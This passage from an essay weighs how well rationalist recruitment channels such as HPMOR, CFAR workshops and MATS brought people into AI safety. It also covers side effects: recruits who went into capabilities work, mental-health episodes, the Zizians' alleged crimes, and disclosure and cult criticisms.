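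Muehlhauser argued in 2013 that direct appeals attracted the wrong people and that a pamphlet had achieved nothing. Gabe and Marius both began with a free book about catastrophic risk, which suggests that a direct appeal can work on some students. But each book was by an Oxford philosopher, neither existed when the institute was handing out its pamphlet, and Gabe also found a campus group to join.

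MATS would do far better than CFAR on almost any measure of the share of graduates who end up in AI safety, because people apply to MATS to become AI safety researchers. By 2017, 43 of CFAR's 894 alumni, or about 5%, counted as successes because they had worked with MIRI or taken concrete steps towards technical AI safety work.

However, a programme's placement rate does not measure its effect, because some participants would have entered the field anyway. If 70 of 100 people on a research programme get jobs in the field, but 60 would have done so without it, the programme has added ten researchers. If five of 100 programmers at a general workshop enter the field, and one would have done so without it, the workshop has added four. The research programme's placement rate is 14 times the workshop's, but its effect is only 2.5 times as large, and the workshop might still be better value if its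 participants paid to attend.

CFAR's count also left out alumni who were doing valuable work if CFAR thought it had not influenced them much, whereas a placement rate includes everyone with a job. There were far fewer jobs in 2017. The newer programmes also have much more funding. Asya's team at Coefficient Giving gave away more than $150 million in 2025, while CFAR had received a total of about $3.5 million from the same funder by June 2022.

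The funder's 2023 survey has the advantage that everyone answered the same question. University groups came first, and 60% of respondents named at least one programme or organisation that Asya's team was funding. Few people named MATS, but it was still new. These results favour the groups over CFAR, but not necessarily the direct approach over the indirect one, since many university groups are about effective altruism rather than AI. The community-first strategy worked this way for Catherine, another of the people Asya described, with effective altruism in place of rationality. She joined the Oxford group, made friends there who cared about AI safety, and argued with them until she became interested too.

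CFAR's own programmes allow a fairer comparison, because CFAR ran both kinds and judged them by the same standard. According to its 2017 report, participants in the AI-focused programmes gained about 3.3 times as much expected impact as those at ordinary workshops. Prior involvement with the community probably explains some of this difference, since people already involved were 2.3 times as likely to count as successes. It would not easily explain all of it, even if everyone in the AI programmes had been involved beforehand and nobody at the ordinary workshops had. But an existing interest in AI is a stronger filter than general involvement, and CFAR did not adjust for either.

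The AI programmes also cost more, since the summer fellowship was free to attend and nearly five times as long as an ordinary workshop. A commenter on *CFAR 2017 Retrospective* found it strange that CFAR planned fewer ordinary workshops when people would pay about $4,000 to attend one. Per day of teaching, or per dollar of donors' money, the ordinary workshops may have done as well as the fellowship.

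### Founders, mentors and funders

A defender of the community-first strategy could reply that the direct programmes came later and depended on people whom the early community had brought together. The best example is the Future of Life Institute. Four of its five founders were CFAR alumni. Volunteers did much of the work of setting it up, and some came from Boston's rationality community, whose shared house, Citadel, was the volunteers' hub. The institute's January 2015 conference brought leading AI researchers together with people who worked on safety, and led to Musk's $10 million for research. Tegmark told CFAR that it had been "instrumental in the birth" of the institute, because meeting so many idealistic people gave him the confidence to go ahead.

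The founders already knew about existential risk without CFAR's help. Tegmark, Tallinn and a third founder, Anthony Aguirre, had worked together on a conference in 2011, and by 2013 they wanted to do more about the danger. Krakovna guessed that without the rationality community some of them would still have started some project, but probably not this institute, and that the conference might not have happened when it did. If she was right, CFAR made a large contribution without having to persuade the founders that existential risk mattered.

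The early community also supplied mentors. Adam, a Harvard student, met Shlegeris at a retreat run by the university's AI safety group, applied to MATS and then went to work at Redwood. Shlegeris had earlier recruited for MIRI and spoken at the workshops it ran with CFAR. A student like Adam could owe part of his career to that community without attending a rationality class. But Stanford students started MATS in their spare time, so not all the newer programmes needed veterans to found them.

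This defence is strongest for the years before about 2015, when there were almost no courses, mentors or jobs for someone worried about AI. It is a weaker argument for continuing to teach rationality first once those existed.

### How much did progress in AI do?

Adam had thought from an early age that superintelligence would be frightening, but he did not expect anyone to build it in his lifetime. He became convinced that the problem was urgent as he watched language models improve. Many people may have had the same experience. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 drew the general public's attention to AI, and people came to think very powerful AI was more likely to arrive soon. If so, progress in AI persuaded people of the risk, and the novel and the workshops only reached a few of them earlier.

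The field's growth gives this explanation only limited support. In *What's going on at CFAR?*, Salamon estimated that when she joined in 2008, perhaps twenty people were working on existential risk from AI, most of them part-time, for a total of about five full-time jobs. By the field estimate cited earlier, there were about 400 in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. Counting from five, the field grew about 37% a year before ChatGPT and has grown about 40% a year since. Salamon's figure is a guess from memory, and the later ones define the field more broadly. But if they are roughly right, the field was already growing fast before ChatGPT.

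Progress in AI also contributed to the field's growth before 2022. AI companies were growing and making news, and famous people such as Musk and Bill Gates were talking about the danger. Keeping up the same percentage also gets harder as a field grows. AI safety gained an average of about 28 full-time workers a year between 2008 and 2022, and more than 230 a year after that. Fiction and camps that reach a few hundred suitable people a year could have supplied a good part of the earlier growth but very little of the later growth.

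Advances in AI could convince someone that the danger was real without showing them what to do about it. Max was convinced in high school, years before ChatGPT, but he got his first job through a chance conversation at a retreat.

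## Recruits to AI companies, harm and distrust (2019–2026)

Someone convinced that AI will matter enormously can also take a job making it more powerful. The people who ran the workshops and camps did not want that, or for participants to become ill, or for a few people from their circle to end up in jail. Most of the evidence about these outcomes comes from single cases and personal testimony, which can show that something happened but not how often.

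### Readers and participants who helped to build AI

When CFAR announced in 2025 that it would hold workshops again, a former participant replied that about ten years earlier, CFAR had finally got them to study how to contribute to AI capabilities, which means making AI more powerful rather than safer. The participant had enjoyed CFAR but now thought this effect had been bad, and was unsure whether anything they had done since came close to undoing it. They suspected that most ways of making people more effective mainly help the capabilities researchers who worry least about disaster. They saw no clear remedy, because CFAR had already been trying to get people to think about consequences.

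The best-known reader to have run an AI company is Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, who was OpenAI's interim chief executive for a few days in November 2023. According to 404 Media's *New OpenAI CEO Was a Character in a Harry Potter Fanfic*, he read HPMOR as Yudkowsky posted it and again in 2022. A player who falls off a broomstick in the book was named after him as a birthday gift. Shear had said on a podcast that he accepted the logic of Yudkowsky's argument for doom, though he put the chance of doom at 5% to 50%. He was already in the technology business when the first chapter appeared, so the novel is more likely to have influenced his opinions than his career.

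The camps offer no comparable case. SPARC counts company leaders among its alumni, and Anthropic has sent it guest speakers, but neither fact shows that a camper went on to build more capable AI.

CFAR's published counts would probably leave out a graduate who trained larger models at an AI company, so they don't show how common such careers are. But at least one participant, Jessica Taylor, chose MIRI over Google.

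Some recruits were likely to end up building AI. Someone who accepts that AI could become far more intelligent than people, but not that its goals would be a problem, has an excellent reason to build it. The recruitment channels were also aimed at people who were good at mathematics and programming, whom AI companies want too.

Many who joined AI companies would reply that they are there to make AI safer. Leslie (2025), in *Rationalist Cults of Silicon Valley*, writes that many rationalists fear a catastrophe and see themselves as working from the inside to prevent it.

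Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 gives both sides some evidence. Duncan's *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (2026) recounts that Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage that gives a large model most of its ability. In his parting note, he wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The note had more than a hundred million views within a day, and over two dozen members of Congress said something had to be done. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put his own estimate of the risk above one in ten within a decade.

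Coxon's opinion would hardly have drawn this much attention if he had not worked there. But he had also spent three years making models more capable, and by his account his colleagues did the same despite their fears. His case is weaker evidence about the novel and the workshops, because people come to worry about AI in many ways.

A recruit's effect also depends on the size of the field they join. Suppose the channels sent 30 additional people into technical safety work and another 30 into capabilities. The safety recruits would make up 5% of a field of 600. The capabilities recruits would make up 0.3% of a field of 10,000, and the companies could more easily have hired somebody else. On these assumptions, the typical capabilities recruit does little harm. A founder or an inventor is much harder to replace, so one of them could have more effect than all the other recruits combined.

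### Illness and high-pressure groups

CFAR now warns people with a history of mania or psychosis that they should probably not attend its workshops. *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* says that everything from meditation retreats to philosophy books to CFAR workshops may trigger an episode in people with that tendency. It also asks everyone to leave cannabis and other recreational drugs at home.

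A reader replied that the organisers of a workshop meant to improve people's grasp of reality should have stopped everything when they found that it sometimes did the opposite. The reader thought that the main benefit of the workshops was meeting people, and that organisers could arrange this without risking anyone's sanity.

Salamon answered that about 1,800 people had attended a CFAR event of four and a half days or longer, and that she knew of two full-blown manic or psychotic episodes during or shortly after these events. The first involved an early participant who had already had a milder episode after reading the Sequences. The second came in about 2018, after one participant took cannabis from another during an exercise in trying unfamiliar things. For comparison, she knew of one episode among people who had committed to attending but had not yet come.

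These numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion, and Salamon did not give the size of the comparison group. If one in 500 people like CFAR's participants had such an episode each year, 1,800 people would have 3.6 episodes a year, or 0.3 a month. The chance of two or more in the month after a workshop would then be about 4%, so the workshops may well have played a part. Salamon also may not have heard of every case. The reader accepted that CFAR might not be unusually bad, but still thought psychosis was far more common among rationalists than in the Mormon congregation of their childhood. Salamon suggested Mormons might be unusually good at avoiding it.

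She also described less dramatic harm, saying she had hurt people by trying to talk with parts of their minds that could not cope with outside pressure. Most of them had not come through the ordinary workshops. Some felt their lives would not matter unless they kept working at CFAR or MIRI, so they could not face losing a job that most people would have quit.

More serious accusations concern small groups around the community. Leslie summarises an essay by Ozy Brennan, a member of the community who knows of about half a dozen groups that went badly wrong. One was Leverage Research, which, Leslie writes, put its employees through intense "debugging" of their minds. Another was Black Lotus, founded by the man CFAR had let help at its 2017 camp. Several people later accused him of abusing his partners. These are commentators' accounts, and no court has established them.

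Brennan thinks such groups attract anxious people who long to be heroic, especially those without the technical skill to get a job in AI safety. If so, the recruiting may have added to the problem, because the workshops persuaded people that AI safety was the most important work in the world when there were very few jobs in it.

### The Zizians

The Zizians are a small group named after Ziz LaSota, whom the authorities describe as their apparent leader. According to WHYY's *A year after border agent’s killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* (2026), they are young, highly intelligent computer scientists who seem to share radical beliefs about veganism, animal rights, gender identity and AI. Police and prosecutors link the group to six deaths, including those of two members. In February 2026, seven members were in jail in three states, awaiting trial.

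| Date and place | Deaths | Main charges | Response of the accused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, California | Emma Borhanian, a member | Murder and attempted murder (Suri Dao and Alexander Leatham) | Dao's lawyer says Dao is not guilty |
| 31 December 2022, Pennsylvania | Richard and Rita Zajko | Murder and conspiracy (their daughter, Michelle Zajko) | Denied it in a 2025 letter |
| 17 January 2025, California | Curtis Lind, a landlord | Murder (Maximilian Snyder) | Pleaded not guilty |
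| 20 January 2025, Vermont | David Maland, a border agent, and Felix Bauckholt, a member | Murder of Maland (Teresa Youngblut) | Pleaded not guilty |

Lind shot and killed Borhanian during an attack in which he was badly wounded, but Courthouse News (2025) reports that prosecutors hold Dao and Leatham responsible for her death. Lind was due to testify at their trial but was killed first. According to Hopkins, prosecutors allege that Snyder killed him to silence him. Leslie writes that Snyder had read LaSota's blog but never met her.

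The Vermont deaths came three days after Lind's. Federal investigators say Youngblut drew a handgun during a traffic stop and shot at Maland without warning. Another agent then wounded her and killed Bauckholt, who they say was reaching for a gun. Youngblut's lawyer says agents forced the two out of the car towards the end of a 36-minute stop (Vermont Business Magazine, *Defense seeks court order directing preservation of evidence*, 2026). He also says he has waited 18 months for the government's evidence and has received little of it. Youngblut could face the death penalty. Keays (2026) reports in *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’* that the hearing on 28 September 2026 was the first in her case for more than a year.

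Prosecutors did not charge Zajko until June 2026. In Keays's *Zizian member tied to border patrol agent killing in Vermont now charged* (2026), the prosecutor says he is certain that she was in the house and arranged the deaths, but did not act alone. He admits, "We don't have a smoking gun."

LaSota faces charges in Maryland involving guns, drugs, trespassing and hindering a police officer. She also faces a federal charge of being an armed fugitive and will represent herself in that case, as Fenton reported in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (2026).

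LaSota and Bauckholt had both attended CFAR events, though never at the same time. Salamon told the news site Open Vallejo that LaSota's behaviour towards other participants had worried her. She tried to persuade a committee of MIRI and CFAR staff not to admit LaSota to the 2018 summer fellowship, but they overruled her. Salamon said she was "physically afraid in a way I've never been with anyone else" when LaSota came. She also asked colleagues not to invite Bauckholt back.

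The admissions process therefore failed even though someone had noticed the danger. This doesn't show that CFAR's classes made anyone violent, since nearly two thousand people took them and LaSota had alarmed Salamon before the fellowship began. Rationalist ideas are a more plausible link to the violence. LaSota had spent a lot of time on LessWrong and, according to Leslie, became obsessed with a rationalist theory that one should never back down from a confrontation.

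The appeal to heroism may also have mattered. Salamon told the New York Times that LaSota and her friends had come to the San Francisco area hoping to be main characters in the story. She thought that when they found they were not, they decided "we're going to be the main characters anyway". Yudkowsky had used a similar image in a 2013 note urging HPMOR readers to be player characters and get involved in the plot. But thousands of people read that note without joining a violent group, and the Zizians came to despise mainstream rationalists and disrupted their events.

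Beam reported in *She Wanted to Save the World From A.I. Then She Started Killing* (2025) that rationalists have asked whether their ideas played a role. Salamon wrote that year that CFAR would try not to admit people of unusually bad character, but that she was not very good at recognising them. She advised participants not to assume that CFAR had carefully vetted everyone they met through it.

### The people who were put off

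Far more people have probably found the rationality community irritating than dangerous. In *Introduction & Takeaways*, Rose reported on Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey of people with promising careers. Respondents more often said they felt negatively about rationalist organisations, writings and forums than about other influences, and more often said that the rationalist ones had set them back. There were exceptions, and some of the same influences had done respondents a lot of good overall. Rose chose not to publish a full ranking, so the size of the difference is unknown.

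People who have learned to reason in this community may be readier to criticise, which could raise the number of complaints without any greater harm. Yudkowsky complained in 2009 that the community's members showed their cleverness by objecting. This would not explain complaints from people who had little to do with rationality.

The survey also understates how many people the channels put off, because Open Philanthropy invited people who were already doing well in the field or seemed likely to. Suppose that 100 promising people go to a workshop and 20 dislike it. If 15 of the 20 then want nothing more to do with AI safety, a later survey can reach only the other 85. Five of those 85, or 6%, would report disliking the workshop, compared with 20% of everyone who attended.

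Other organisations also lose people this way, and Rose's comparison could still be fair if they lose them at the same rate. But if people put off by rationality tend to leave completely, while people bored by a university group do not, the true gap is wider than the survey suggests. To find out, someone would have to track down people who attended once and never came back.

### What participants were entitled to know

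Some of the distrust comes from the complaint that CFAR misled people by teaching them general skills while hoping to recruit them for AI safety. A workshop participant might spend an evening discussing with an instructor whether to leave a job. The advice may be excellent, but the participant would want to know if the instructor hopes they will work on AI.

A former CFAR employee made a broader version of this complaint in 2025, in the comments on *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops*. He had worked there for three years, until 2019, and said he would strongly discourage friends and relatives from attending. He said he had seen some staff put their own agendas ahead of participants' interests, often without disclosing them. He thought that at least 95% of participants had no problem, and that the exceptions were people whom a staff member saw as useful for something.

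Five percent of a 25-person workshop is about one person, which would be a small number for most kinds of complaint. But nobody could know in advance who that person would be, and recruiters were most likely to be interested in the most talented people. The former employee felt unable to give details, and another reader objected that this made the accusation impossible to answer.

Salamon rejected the charge. She wrote that she had always felt a duty of care, and that she generally told participants when an aim such as recruiting for AI safety affected how she dealt with them. She did admit a mistake in how the group worked, which was that newcomers picked up its view of what mattered and had too little say in forming it. Someone pointed out that people who disclose a conflict of interest are usually just as biased as those who don't, even though others trust them more. Salamon granted that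 this might be true.

Among CFAR's programmes, the complaint is weakest for the workshops for computer scientists, which MIRI openly used to find staff. An instructor at those workshops recalled that he might spend days in deep personal conversation with someone, then sit in a meeting where staff quickly ruled that person out. He said that this could feel callous, but that he knew of no participant whom the staff had exploited or treated badly, and that those who were unhappy had mostly thought the workshop a waste of time.

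The complaint is strongest for the ordinary workshops CFAR ran before December 2016, while it presented itself as cause-neutral. CFAR's defenders can say that the lessons were useful whatever the teachers hoped for, that some founders had no such aim, and that Yudkowsky had published his plan in 2009. Participants who came from LessWrong probably knew about the plan, but those who heard of CFAR from a colleague at a technology company may not have.

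CFAR has since invited criticism. In *What’s going on at CFAR?*, its fundraising appeal, Salamon asked readers, "Did we help you? Harm you?"

### How critics use this history

Journalists and essayists have retold the story of the novel and the workshops many times, not always accurately. 404 Media reported that Yudkowsky wrote HPMOR between 2010 and 2015 explicitly as a recruiting tool, but there is good evidence of that purpose only from 2012. It also reported that the Long-Term Future Fund gave $28,000 for copies of the book, but a private donor paid for them. It named Yudkowsky as CFAR's founder; he helped start it, but CFAR's own list of founders doesn't include him.

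The novel did draw people in. Bloomberg Businessweek (2023) described Sonia Joseph, who first read it at 14 and read it four times in her teens. She looked for the author's other writing and became interested in rationalism, and then in effective altruism. She felt out of place at her school in suburban Massachusetts, and said the story "very much appeals to smart outsiders".

Kleske (2026) goes further in *Rationalists*, tracing OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind to the rationalist subculture and describing the workshops as a pipeline into AI safety jobs at these companies and at MIRI. CFAR's 2019 count partly supports him, since more than half of the alignment researchers on its list had been to a workshop. But it covered only safety researchers, who are a small part of each company's staff. The claim about Anthropic is weaker, because Anthropic was founded in 2021, a year after CFAR stopped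 holding public workshops, though earlier alumni could still have joined. DeepMind was founded in 2010, before CFAR or SPARC existed, so only the community's ideas could have influenced its beginnings.

Other critics call the whole community a cult. Greg Epstein, a chaplain at Harvard, told the New York Times that it would not need to be much more "cult-y" to count as one. SFist's *NYT Gives Some Slightly Better PR to Berkeley Rationalist Group* (2025) quotes him comparing it to fundamentalist religions that distract people from present problems with "some fantastical future". The comparison fits groups like the Zizians much better than it fits people who read a novel or attended a four-day workshop. The former employee's warning also appeared under CFAR's own announcement, where readers' votes on it were almost evenly split, which a cult would be unlikely to allow.

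Duncan uses this history most directly. Writing a week after Coxon resigned, he argued that people need to know who is giving such warnings to judge them realistically. The loudest warnings, he wrote, come from one internet subculture, whose alumni work at the AI companies and the organisations that fund safety research. He describes a ceremony in December 2025 where nearly five hundred people filled a Berkeley music hall, many of them employees of organisations trying to build or contain AI. At its darkest point, the organiser told them he didn't think they were going to make it. Duncan also cites the fan fiction, workshops that former participants called coercive, and the six deaths.

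He is right that this background matters when the public has to take someone's word. If Anthropic's researchers say that a model is safe or dangerous, few outsiders can check, so it is reasonable to ask whether those researchers learned their opinions from one another. Ten researchers who all accepted the argument from the same blog posts provide much less independent confirmation than ten who reached it separately.

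But Duncan's account fits the early leaders of the field better than the people who work in it now. Most respondents to Open Philanthropy's 2023 survey did not count Yudkowsky's writing among their main influences. Stuart Russell, who wrote a book on the dangers of AI, was an established computer scientist and did not need Yudkowsky's novel to reach his conclusions. The crimes that prosecutors allege against a few people who attended CFAR events are not evidence about whether a very capable AI would share human goals.
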